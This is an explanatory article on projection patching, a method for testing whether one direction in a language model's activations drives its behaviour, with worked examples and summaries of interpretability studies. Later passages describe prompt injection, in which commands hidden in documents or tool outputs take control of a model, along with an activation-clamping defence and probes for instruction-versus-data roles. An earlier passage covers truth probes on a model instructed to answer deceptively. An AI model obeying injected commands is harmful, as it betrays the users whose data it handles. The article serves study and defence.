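# Projection-shift interventions: patching one direction of a language model's activations to test whether it drives behaviour

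## Activations, directions and the question a probe leaves open

A projection-shift intervention, or projection patching, is an experiment on the internal state of a language model. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, pauses partway through the computation, changes a single quantity to the value it takes at that point when the model runs on a different prompt, and lets the computation continue. If the answer moves towards the one the model gives to the other prompt, that is evidence that the quantity helps to produce that answer. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network does from the computations inside it. It combines the older practices of training small classifiers on a model's internal state to find out what information is there and copying whole internal states from one run into another.

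### How a transformer builds an activation

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Different models split text differently, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model then looks up a vector for each token. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021).

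A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each computes an update and adds it, so the vector at any depth is a running total, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer ℓ as

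h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h_0 is the vector the model looked up for the token. (The formula omits a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) The value of this vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. Because layers only add, information that an early layer puts into the stream stays there until a later layer adds something that cancels it, and this is why it makes sense to look for a piece of information halfway up the stack.

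In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation on the fifth token at layer 10 depends only on the lower layers at the first five tokens. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) uses this ordering to define an edited run, in which the experimenter replaces the value at one location and the model recomputes everything downstream.

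The activation on the last token of the prompt is therefore the only one that can draw on the whole prompt. In "The Colosseum is in", the activation on "Colosseum" contains no information about the word "in", which comes later. The model computes the first token of its reply from the activation on "in" after the last layer. It also makes a prediction at every earlier position, but doesn't use those predictions to generate the reply. To generate the second token, the model appends the first to the prompt and runs again. Information that the lower layers have assembled about the Colosseum at its own position can affect the first token only if attention carries it to the last token of the prompt.

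The last step, unembedding, turns the final activation into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of them all, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. If "Rome" scores 3 more than "Paris", it is e³, or about 20, times as probable, whatever the other tokens score. Experiments with two possible answers often record this logit difference. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) show a model factual statements and take the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False" at the final prompt token, so a change of sign means that the model has switched its answer.

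### Features as directions

A feature is, loosely, a property that a model's activations represent, for example that the text is in French, that a statement is false, or that the user has asked for something harmful. The residual stream gives no reason to expect each feature to have its own entry in the vector, because no single entry has a privileged meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, and rotate the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour.

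Researchers usually work from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a feature as a direction in activation space. The direction is a unit vector v, and the feature's strength in an activation h is roughly the projection v·h, a single number that measures how far h extends along v. Adding more of v to h should then push the model towards behaviour associated with the feature.

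Two dimensions are enough to see the arithmetic. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let h = (2, 1). The projection is

v·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

Subtracting 2v from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to v and so contributes nothing to the projection. The activation (6, −2) also has a projection of 2, since 3.6 − 1.6 = 2, but it is far from (2, 1). With thousands of dimensions, far more activations share a projection, and they may have little else in common.

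It is still unclear how far the hypothesis holds. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak one, in which they work for some concepts. They find support for the weak version and many counterexamples to the strong one, including features spread over several interacting subspaces and algorithms that depend on nonlinear transformations. Researchers have found a direction that steers refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that this direction may not be the only way, or the whole way, the model represents refusal.

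### Two ways to estimate a direction

The experimenter has to estimate v from examples, usually from prompts in two conditions. The simpler method, the difference of means, is to average the activations in each condition, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) did this by running LLaMA-2 models on short factual statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and subtracting the mean activation of the false statements from that of the true ones.

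The other method trains a linear probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe as a classifier that predicts some property from a model's internal representation while the model stays fixed. A linear probe computes a weighted sum w·h plus a constant and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Scaling the weights w to length 1 gives a direction perpendicular to the boundary between the classes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) identifies the "truth direction" with this normal vector.

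Marks and Tegmark describe how the two methods can disagree on the same data, and four made-up activations show the same disagreement. Suppose truth moves an activation by (1, 0) and falsehood by (−1, 0). A second feature, such as sentence length, moves it by (1, 1) for long sentences and (−1, −1) for short ones, independently of truth.

| Statement | Activation | Projection onto the difference of means, (1, 0) | Projection onto the probe's direction, (0.71, −0.71) |
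|---|---|---|---|
| True, long | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.71 |
| True, short | (0, −1) | 0 | 0.71 |
| False, long | (0, 1) | 0 | −0.71 |
| False, short | (−2, −1) | −2 | −0.71 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means recovers the direction along which truth varies. This direction classifies poorly here, because a short true statement and a long false one both project to 0. Logistic regression, the most common way to train a linear probe, tends towards the boundary with the widest margin when the data are separable. Its direction therefore tilts away from sentence length and classifies all four statements correctly, but it is 45 degrees off the truth direction.

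In real models, both methods usually classify well. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports the best accuracy for logistic regression and a second linear classifier, and reasonable accuracy for the difference of means. However, Marks and Tegmark found that directions with about equal accuracy differed considerably in how much they changed a model's answers when added to its activations.

### Decodable is not the same as used

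High probe accuracy shows that a feature is decodable, meaning that a simple classifier can extract information about it from the activations. It does not show whether the rest of the network uses that information. Belinkov attributes this gap to how probes are trained. The experimenter trains the model first, then freezes it and trains the probe on its activations, and this second step does not involve the model's original task.

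In a hypothetical shop, German-speaking customers always quote prices in euros and English-speaking customers always quote them in dollars. The shop's language model replies in the language of the message, regardless of currency. Its activation has two entries: the first is 1 for German and −1 for English, and the second is 1 for euros and −1 for dollars. The logit of "Danke" minus the logit of "Thanks" is four times the first entry. Every German message therefore gives (1, 1) and every English one (−1, −1), so a probe that uses only the second entry identifies the currency perfectly. But changing that entry from 1 to −1 in a German message leaves the logit difference at 4, whereas making the same change to the first entry takes it to −4. Both estimation methods return a direction exactly halfway between language and currency, because the two always vary together in these messages.

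Real datasets have milder forms of the same problem. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe for grammatical category may be detecting the identity of individual words. For a truth probe, a likely confound is plausibility. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text correlated at 0.85. When they inserted "not" into the statements, the correlation became −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Mixing the two datasets breaks up this correlation, but it doesn't address others that no one has thought of.

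Even when a probe correctly identifies a feature, the network may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. They then trained a probe on the networks' representations of new sentences in both tenses. For one network, the probe identified the tense 82.8% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. When the same network was trained on an equal quantity of ordinary pairs, the probe scored 82.9%. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a further experiment on the full training set, starting with random vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4%. These networks were older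 sentence encoders, not transformers, but the results show that a network can represent a property that is not useful for its task.

Tiwari and colleagues looked for a gap between what a probe reads and what drives the answer in a more recent model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the direction of a truth probe into smaller components with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Some components ranked high both in the probe's weights and in their estimated influence on the model's True/False margin. Removing these shared components switched the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing components that ranked high only for the probe switched 6%, and removing random ones switched 1%. The probe's reading changed far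 more when they removed the probe-only components than when they removed the shared ones. This is one preprint on one small open-weight model, but it is a useful warning because the team took the direction as a whole to be causally effective and still found that much of what the probe weighted contributed little.

Earlier intervention studies gave mixed evidence on whether models use the information that probes find. Belinkov reviews two of them. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's representations, and its handling of verb agreement improved. Elazar and colleagues deleted whatever successive probes could find, and saw that high probe accuracy did not reliably mean a large loss of performance. A probe can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in a vision transformer that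 counts objects, swapping certain middle-layer activations changed the model's answer even though a probe recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could recover the count from activations on the objects, but those activations had no effect on the answer.

### Copying a whole activation

The standard way to test for use is activation patching, and its plainest form is full-state patching, which replaces an entire activation. It takes two prompts. The donor supplies the new activation and the recipient receives it; papers more often call them source and base, target or destination. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with "The Eiffel Tower is in" as donor and "The Colosseum is in" as recipient. The experimenter

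1. runs the model on the donor prompt and saves the activation at a chosen layer and position;
2. runs it on the recipient prompt, untouched, and notes that it prefers "Rome";
3. runs it on the recipient prompt again, puts the saved activation in place of the recipient's own, and lets the later layers proceed from there.

If the model now prefers "Paris", something in the activation was enough to change the answer in this context. A probe can't show this because it doesn't change the model's computation.

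The choice of prompts narrows down what the patched activations might represent. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several facts that the activations for the Colosseum prompt hold at once: the sentence is in English, it concerns this landmark, and it states a location. A patch between two English sentences about a landmark's location leaves the language and the type of statement unchanged, so it tests only what differs between them. If the donor prompt were the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", the patch would test the language instead.

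A full-state patch, though, transfers every difference between the two activations at once. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum differ in city, country, age and the spelling of their names. When Lincroft and colleagues passed the layer-20 activation on "Tower" directly through the unembedding to see which words it was closest to, "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. Patching that activation into the Colosseum prompt changed the output from "Rome" to "Paris". The model may have used a representation of the city directly or worked out the city in later layers from the landmark's identity, and a full-state patch gives the same result either way.

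Marks and Tegmark swapped activations between a prompt ending in a false statement, that Chicago is in Canada, and one in which "Toronto" made it true. In LLaMA-2-13B, swapping the activations over the end of the statement and its full stop strongly affected whether the model answered "TRUE". Because of their position, Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that these activations represent the statement's truth. But they could also carry the city's name, or the fact that the city and the country often appear together in text. An experimenter has to swap less than the whole vector to tell which of these affects the answer. Makelov and colleagues describe the smallest such swap, which replaces the recipient activation's projection onto one direction v with the donor's and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

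## How projection patching works

### The formula, with an example

Relative to a unit vector v, any activation h is the sum of two parts: (v·h)v, which lies along v, and a remainder at right angles to v. If h_R is the recipient's activation and h_D the donor's, Makelov and colleagues define the patched activation as

h' = h_R + (v·h_D − v·h_R)v.

The term in brackets is the projection shift, and it is the only thing that passes from the donor to the recipient.

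Take v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), h_R = (1, 2, 3) and h_D = (5, 5, 1). The projections are

v·h_R = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 and v·h_D = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7,

so the shift is 4.8 and

h' = (1, 2, 3) + 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.88, 5.84, 3).

The new projection is 0.6 × 3.88 + 0.8 × 5.84 = 7, the donor's value. Subtracting the part along v shows that nothing else has changed. The remainder is (1, 2, 3) − 2.2v = (−0.32, 0.24, 3) before the edit and (3.88, 5.84, 3) − 7v = (−0.32, 0.24, 3) after it. The edit does not use the donor's remainder, (0.8, −0.6, 1).

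The remainder stays the same only at the point of the edit, because the next layer rescales the activation before using it. The simplest form of rescaling divides the vector by a multiple of its length. Here the edit increases the length from 3.74 to 7.63, so the third entry shrinks from 0.80 to 0.39 of the vector's length. In a model with thousands of dimensions, one projection usually makes up much less of the length, but a very large shift can still weaken everything else in the activation.

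Many papers write the edit with a matrix. Multiplying a vector by P = vvᵀ keeps only its part along v, so

h' = h_R + vvᵀ(h_D − h_R).

In the example, h_D − h_R is (4, 3, −2), and its projection is again 4.8. Replacing P with I − P, where I is the identity matrix, gives the complementary patch, which keeps the recipient's projection and takes everything else from the donor. Here it produces (2.12, 1.16, 1), whose projection is still 2.2.

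Running both patches shows how an effect divides between the direction and the rest of the activation. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran both on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that had to choose between a weather tool and a calculator. The donor and recipient prompts called for different tools. At layers 18 to 22, patching the projection onto one direction switched the model's choice in 82% to 98% of 100 prompt pairs, while the complementary patch switched it in 4% to 7%.

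The formula requires v to have length 1. A probe's raw weights w usually have some other length, in which case the experimenter has to divide by w·w:

h' = h_R + ((w·h_D − w·h_R) / (w·w)) w.

For instance, w = (3, 4, 0) points the same way as v but is five times as long. Its dot products with the two activations are 11 and 35, and w·w is 25, so the edit adds the correct amount, 24/25 × (3, 4, 0) = (2.88, 3.84, 0). Without the division it would add (72, 96, 0), which is 25 times the correct amount.

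Some features may need several directions. The experimenter can add up the separate edits if the directions are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and all are at right angles to one another. Adding edits along overlapping directions counts the overlap twice. Suppose v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the recipient is (0, 0) and the donor is (1, 0). The two shifts are 1 and 0.6, and adding both edits gives (1.36, 0.48), which overshoots the donor's projection on both directions. Orthonormalising the directions first fixes this. Subtracting from v₂ its part along v₁ leaves (0, 0.8), which scales to (0, 1). The shifts are now 1 and 0, and the result is (1, 0), which equals the donor because the two directions span the whole plane. With the orthonormal directions as the columns of a matrix V, the formula becomes h' = h_R + VVᵀ(h_D − h_R).

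This formula also covers patching a single neuron, where v is 1 in one entry and 0 in all the others. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses this fact to treat many kinds of activation patching as the same operation on different subspaces.

### From prompt pairs to a measurement

An experiment repeats the edit over many pairs of prompts:

1. Build matched pairs. The two prompts should differ in the feature under study and in as little else as possible, and they should have the same number of tokens so that positions correspond. One pair from Yu and colleagues sets a request for the weather in Reykjavik against a request to add 24 and 76, after the same system instruction.
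2. Estimate v on separate data and then fix it, because a direction estimated on the test pairs may fit their accidents. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, estimated a direction from one set of adjectives and tested it on film reviews that used others.
3. Run the model on the donor prompt and save v·h_D at the chosen layer and token. (Choosing these is a problem of its own.)
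4. Run the model on the recipient prompt. At the same layer and the corresponding token, compute v·h_R and add the shift times v.
5. Continue the forward pass with the model's weights unchanged.
6. Compare the logit difference between the donor's answer and the recipient's with its value in the unedited recipient run. The flip rate is the share of recipients on which the model's choice changes to the donor's.
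7. Let the model generate text from the edited run and read what it writes.

Each pair of prompts allows two experiments, because either prompt can be the donor. In the example, swapping the donor and recipient makes the shift −4.8. When one prompt is intact and the other corrupted, Heimersheim and Nanda call patching from the intact prompt into the corrupted one "denoising" and the reverse "noising".

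The donor is usually called the "source", but some papers use that word for the recipient. In *CAuSE* (2025), a paper on explaining classifier decisions, the "base" input supplies the value and the "source" input receives it. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) also use "source" for the prompt they edit, and they call the prompt that supplies the new value the "partner".

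A mistake in saving the activation can invalidate the experiment, as Ruscio and Thompson (2026) acknowledge in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. In an earlier version, they rescaled the final activation without noticing that the software had already done so. The top token they computed from it matched the model's actual top token on only 16% to 88% of test prompts, depending on the model. They had concluded that raising the correct answer's projection almost never changed Qwen2.5-3B's answer. In the corrected experiment, which also used different prompts, raising the projection made the correct first token the top token in 90.7% of the model's failures. Recomputing the logits from an unedited saved activation and comparing them with the model's own catches this kind of error. Another quick check is to use a prompt as its own donor, which should leave the output unchanged.

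### Other edits along the same direction

Projection patching is easy to confuse with three other edits that also add a multiple of v. The edits differ in how they set that multiple, which becomes clear when there is more than one recipient. Let the second recipient be (3, 4, 2), whose projection onto v is 5.

| Edit | Formula | First recipient, (1, 2, 3) | New projection | Second recipient, (3, 4, 2) | New projection |
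|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection patching to 7 | h + (7 − v·h)v | (3.88, 5.84, 3) | 7 | (4.2, 5.6, 2) | 7 |
| Steering by addition of 4.8 | h + 4.8v | (3.88, 5.84, 3) | 7 | (5.88, 7.84, 2) | 9.8 |
| Projection removal | h − (v·h)v | (−0.32, 0.24, 3) | 0 | (0, 0, 2) | 0 |
| One-sided clamping at 4 | h − max(0, v·h − 4)v | (1, 2, 3) | 2.2 | (2.4, 3.2, 2) | 4 |

Steering by adding 4.8 gives the same result as patching for the first recipient, because patching also shifts its projection by 4.8. The second recipient already has a projection of 5, so steering takes it to 9.8, past the donor's 7, while patching takes both recipients to 7. Steering needs no donor and no measurement of the recipient, so it is easy to apply throughout a long generation. As an additional test, Tigges and colleagues added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction while a model continued a glowing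 film review, and the continuations became steadily more negative. They were wary of this evidence because large additions can take activations outside their normal range, and they relied partly on their patching results for confidence in it.

Projection removal, which many papers call directional ablation, sets the projection to 0. This tests whether the model's behaviour depends on the projection, but 0 may not be a neutral value. If v·h is 2.2 for one kind of prompt and 7 for the other, an activation with a projection of 0 resembles neither. Replacing the projection with its average over a dataset avoids this problem.

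One-sided clamping changes only activations beyond a threshold, so it suits defences that should leave ordinary inputs alone. Yu and colleagues built such an edit against prompt injection, in which commands hidden in a document or a tool's output take control of a model. They measured the average projection on harmless prompts and subtracted λ times any excess over it. With λ = 1 this is a clamp, but larger values push projections that exceed the harmless average below it. In one test they used λ = 32, which cut the attack success rate from 46% to 26% without changing accuracy on harmless tasks. With a threshold of 4, the same setting would move the second recipient's projection from 5 to −27 and leave the first recipient's unchanged, although the two initially differ by only 2.8.

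These edits all assume that one direction covers both conditions, with low values for one and high values for the other. Features with many values, such as which object a riddle describes, may have a separate direction for each value. Gong and colleagues therefore used two vectors to swap concepts. They removed the edited activation's component along the old concept's direction and added the new concept's direction, at a strength measured on the partner prompt. They counted a swap as clean if the partner's answer entered the model's top ten tokens and the original answer dropped out of them. Across five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, 15.7% to 59.4% of swaps were clean, compared with 6.8% to 54.9% when they only added the new concept and at most 1.7% when they only removed the old one.

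### Which value to patch in

The target in the formula, v·h_D, comes from one paired donor. For this pair of prompts, the patch therefore tests what the model would do with the recipient if only its projection were changed to match the donor's. The result also depends on any peculiarity of that donor. If the donor's projection is unusually low for its condition, the patch will be weak regardless of whether the direction drives behaviour.

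The experimenter can average out such accidents by setting each recipient's projection to the mean over all prompts in the donor condition, which also removes the need for a donor for each recipient. But this gives every recipient the same value, when the natural values vary. Adding the difference between the two conditions' means to each recipient's projection keeps that variation. If the two recipients above make up their condition, their mean projection is 3.6. If the donors' mean is 7, the edit adds 3.4 to each recipient's projection, giving 5.6 and 8.4, which have the donors' mean and the recipients' original spread.

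Setting the projection to a low percentile of the donor condition's projections, and then to higher ones, also shows how much of the quantity the behaviour requires. Ruscio and Thompson used percentiles to study factual questions that language models get wrong. They gave 500 questions from the PopQA dataset to each of eight open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a question as a failure if the first token of the correct answer was not the model's top choice among tokens containing a letter or digit, and each model had 358 to 426 failures. In 23% to 42% of failures, the correct answer was still decodable from the middle layers, meaning that when they applied the unembedding there, the correct token scored higher than the first tokens of other answers to the same type of question.

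The direction in this experiment does not come from a probe or from averages over examples. It is the vector u that the unembedding uses for the correct token, scaled to length 1, and the edit takes place on the final activation, immediately before the unembedding. There the token's logit is simply the projection multiplied by a constant. For each model, the experimenters collected the answer projections from the 57 to 124 questions that it had answered correctly, and took a target T from this distribution. They then replaced the activation in each failure with

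h' = h + (T − u·h)u.

As a control, they moved the activation the same distance in a random direction.

| Target | Failures in which the correct token then ranked first (range over eight models) |
|---|---|
| 25th percentile of successes | 31.9–81.7% |
| Median of successes | 83.0–92.2% |
| Mean of successes | 79.0–92.7% |
| 75th percentile of successes | 94.4–98.4% |
| Random direction, same distance as for the median | 0.0–0.6% |

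The control rules out the possibility that any disturbance of this size would have produced the correct token. But it is a weak control, because in thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to u and hardly affects the token's logit. Since that logit is proportional to the projection, a high enough target was also almost bound to work. More informatively, a target typical of the model's successes was usually enough, so most failures would have started correctly if the answer had had that much support. Ruscio and Thompson acknowledge that this does not explain why the support was low. Decodable answers were no easier to recover. At the median target, the recovery rate was 74% to 90% for failures in which one of the three decoders they used could find the answer, and 83% to 92% for all failures.

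The remaining failures show that an edit along one direction can affect other outputs. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 8 and its competitor 12, both unembedding vectors have length 1, and their dot product is 0.3. Raising the correct token's projection by 3 takes its logit to 11, but also adds 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to the competitor, which stays ahead at 12.9. Raising it by 6 puts the correct token narrowly ahead, at 14 against 13.8. Ruscio and Thompson calculated in advance which competitors would stay ahead at the median target. They predicted this for 7.3% to 16.4% of each model's failures, and the edit recovered none of them. On five Qwen3 models the share was higher, and the recovery rate ranged from 47.0% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 85.4% for the largest (14 billion).

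They also tried setting the competitor's projection to its typical value in successes. Alone, this recovered only 2.6% to 7.6% of failures. Adding it to the first edit usually helped, but at the 75th percentile the combination did worse than the first edit alone in two models. The second edit could also raise the competitor's projection when it was already below the target, so for the Qwen3 models they switched to a one-sided clamp that could only lower it.

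When the eight models generated text after the median edit, the first token was correct in 82.7% to 92.5% of failures, in line with the logits. The full answer was correct in only 30.5% to 38.0%, a gap that the logits alone would not have shown. The edit applied only to the first step of generation, and some of the recovered tokens could also begin the name of something else.

The last option is to extrapolate beyond the values either condition produces. This gives larger effects, but they may come from activations the model would never produce itself. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) extrapolates without a donor. It gives the recipient's own projection the sign of the desired class and multiplies its size by 4, so 2.2 would become 8.8 or −8.8, and 5 would become 20 or −20. This edit widens the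 differences between recipients, whereas patching gives them all the same value.

### Where the method came from

Geiger and colleagues developed the general technique, which they called interchange intervention, to test whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. They treated the network as a causal model, a set of variables linked by equations. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) defines an intervention as setting some of these variables to fixed values and leaving the other equations unchanged. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we hypothesize that it adds the first two and then the third. If the algorithm is given 1, 2 and 3, but its intermediate sum is replaced with the 9 it computes when given 4, 5 and 6, it returns 9 + 3 = 12. If replacing some internal state of the network in the same way also gives 12, that state behaves like the intermediate sum.

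A network may spread such a variable over many neurons, each of which also does other work. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to handle this. DAS learns a rotation Q, rewrites the activation h as z = Qh, swaps some of the coordinates of z between two runs, and rotates back (*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2025). Swapping a single coordinate is projection patching along one row of Q. Training adjusts Q until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts, and further swaps on held-out data test the result. In its first two experiments, DAS found perfect alignments, one for whether two items are equal and one for whether one word entails another. Closer examination showed that the entailment representation was made up of representations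 of the individual words. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) generalises the method from rotations to any reversible translation of the network's variables.

Ravfogel and colleagues used probes to find directions to edit in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. They tested it on sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The blank should be "is", because it lies outside the relative clause "the officers love" and so belongs with "skater". They trained classifiers to distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them, which gave them eight orthogonal directions. To keep information about number out of these directions, they used only training sentences in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural. They then edited the activation at the blank so that all eight classifiers would place it inside the clause. If BERT uses this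 information to choose the verb, it should now lean towards "are", which agrees with "officers". The classifiers could find the clause boundary at every layer, but only edits in the middle layers changed the verb in the expected way.

Tigges and colleagues combined paired donors with single directions in a method they called directional activation patching, and credited the idea to Geiger and colleagues. They compared several ways of estimating a direction for positive and negative sentiment in pythia-1.4b, a small open-weight model. On reviews built from a template, patching along the difference of means reversed the model's verdict 81.8% of the time. On 460 pairs of phrases from real film reviews, patching along the same direction reversed it only 17.4% of the time. A direction from DAS scored 100% and 53.5% respectively, but they had trained it to change the output, which can inflate the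 effect. A random direction scored 0% and 0.6%. All these figures are for the best layer, so they are somewhat high.

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls whether a model answers from its prompt or from its own knowledge. A typical prompt stated that the capital of France is London, told the model either to use or to ignore this context, and asked for the capital. The correct answer was "London" if the model was told to use the context and "Paris" if it was told to ignore it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task and made pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction, with one prompt as the donor and the other as the recipient. At the last token after layer 16, they replaced the recipient's projection onto a unit vector u with the donor's, and trained u to make the donor's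 answer as likely as possible.

They then removed the instruction from the prompt and, instead of taking the projection from a donor, set it to 6 for "use the context" or −6 for "ignore it". They had chosen these values on a validation set. With only this one number edited at one layer, the model gave the correct answer in both settings for 83% of questions, compared with 95% when it received the instruction in words and no edit.

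The same u also worked in the original instruct model, which had never seen the task, which suggests that fine-tuning did not create the direction. In that model, the edit gave 73% accuracy without any examples in the prompt, far more than the written instruction did. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-7B. Across versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the model did better at the task when its projections under the two instructions were further apart, with a correlation of 0.908. Without examples, the edit scored 0% in one version, the base model, which they attribute to its lack of training in following instructions. With ten worked examples in the prompt, however, the edit raised the base model's accuracy well above what the written instruction achieved.

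## Choosing the layer and token position

A projection patch applies at one layer and one token position, together called its site. Patching the same direction can switch nearly every answer at one site and none at another, so a weak result may only mean that the experimenter chose the wrong site.

### Why the final prompt token is the usual site

Any information in the prompt that affects the first token of the reply must reach the activation on the last prompt token by the last layer, and it often gets there much earlier. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) measured how early this happens for addition in Llama-3-8B. The prompts asked for the sum of two numbers below 1,000. Every sum in the test is a single token for this model, so it gives its whole answer in one step. Yan paired prompts that the model answered correctly, with one as the donor and the other as the recipient.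 At each layer, Yan replaced the recipient's activation on the last token with the donor's, and in a separate run replaced the activations on all the other tokens instead.

| Layer patched | Model gives the donor's sum after a patch to the last token | Model gives the donor's sum after a patch to all other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | 0% | about 99% |
| 17–32 | 100% | about 0% |

Yan then switched off attention in the upper layers. Switching it off from layer 17 upwards reduced accuracy to about zero, but starting at layer 18 left at least 99.9% of the answers correct. Both experiments suggest that attention finishes moving the relevant information in layer 17, although Yan places the boundary at layer 16 in some passages and 17 in others.

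Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) reached a similar answer for the same model by a different method in *All for One*, which studied sums of three numbers. For roughly the first half of the network, they prevented each token from receiving any information about the particular numbers elsewhere in the prompt. After those layers, they let only the last token draw on the others, and only in layers 15 and 16. They number layers from 0, so these are the sixteenth and seventeenth, in line with Yan's result. The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model solved, but for multiplying two numbers it solved 71.0% of the problems that the full model solved.

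Information can also reach the final token in stages. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patched every token of a 34-token prompt that asked whether something was short-term or long-term, and found the effect at the words "short-term or long-term" in layers 12 to 26 and at the final token in layers 20 to 35. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and found that what a patch transferred depended on the layer. Patching the token that named a shape, at layer 15 or below, made the model answer the donor's question about the recipient's image, while patching the final colon from layer 30 onwards made it give the donor's answer.

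One reason not to choose the last layers by default is that a patch there may work because the activation already contains the answer, in which case it reveals little about how the model reached it. Directions can also become less general with depth. Yan estimated a direction for each possible sum of the ones digits, separately for prompts with different tens digits. Across these contexts, directions for the same ones sum had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 at layer 17 but only 0.41 at layer 28. Directions from one context mostly failed to edit digits in another unless Yan first rotated them to fit.

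### Source role and tool choice

Yu and colleagues directly compared where a feature can be read with where editing it affects the model's behaviour. They studied source role, which is whether a piece of text is an instruction for the model to carry out or data for it to process. A model that confuses the two may obey a command in an email that the user only wanted summarised.

They first tested whether a probe could identify source role at the final prompt token. They combined 60 commands with six families of phrasing, two roles and two formats, giving 1,440 prompts per model. "Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76" makes the calculation an instruction, and "Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76" makes it data. Each also appeared with the command in quotation marks. In the strictest test, quotation marks accompanied one role in training and the other in testing, so a probe that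 had learned to detect the marks would fail. The score was the probability that the probe ranked a random instruction above a random piece of data, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that used only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508.

They then used the difference of means between instructions and data as the role direction and tested it on the 100 weather and calculator pairs described earlier. Each prompt told the model to reply with only the name of a tool. They again patched the final prompt token, which in a chat model is the end of the template text that opens the model's reply, not the last word of the user's request. Besides the projection and complementary patches, Yu and colleagues patched the whole activation in Qwen-2.5-7B. Each cell below shows the average change in the logit difference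 between the two tools, followed by the share of choices that switched.

| Layer | Role direction | Complementary patch | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 (0%) | 0.06 (0%) | 0.14 (0%) |
| 12 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.12 (0%) | 0.22 (0%) |
| 16 | 0.84 (0%) | 0.41 (0%) | 1.21 (0%) |
| 18 | 28.51 (82%) | 5.23 (4%) | 34.42 (100%) |
| 20 | 33.26 (96%) | 6.81 (6%) | 41.05 (100%) |
| 22 | 38.64 (98%) | 7.52 (7%) | 47.11 (100%) |

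From layer 18 onward, patching one direction produces just over 80% of the shift that patching the whole activation produces. At layers 8 to 16, patching the same kind of direction switches no choices, even though role is already decodable there. In another test, on synthetic tool outputs, a probe trained on five templates and tested on a sixth classified every example correctly at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16.

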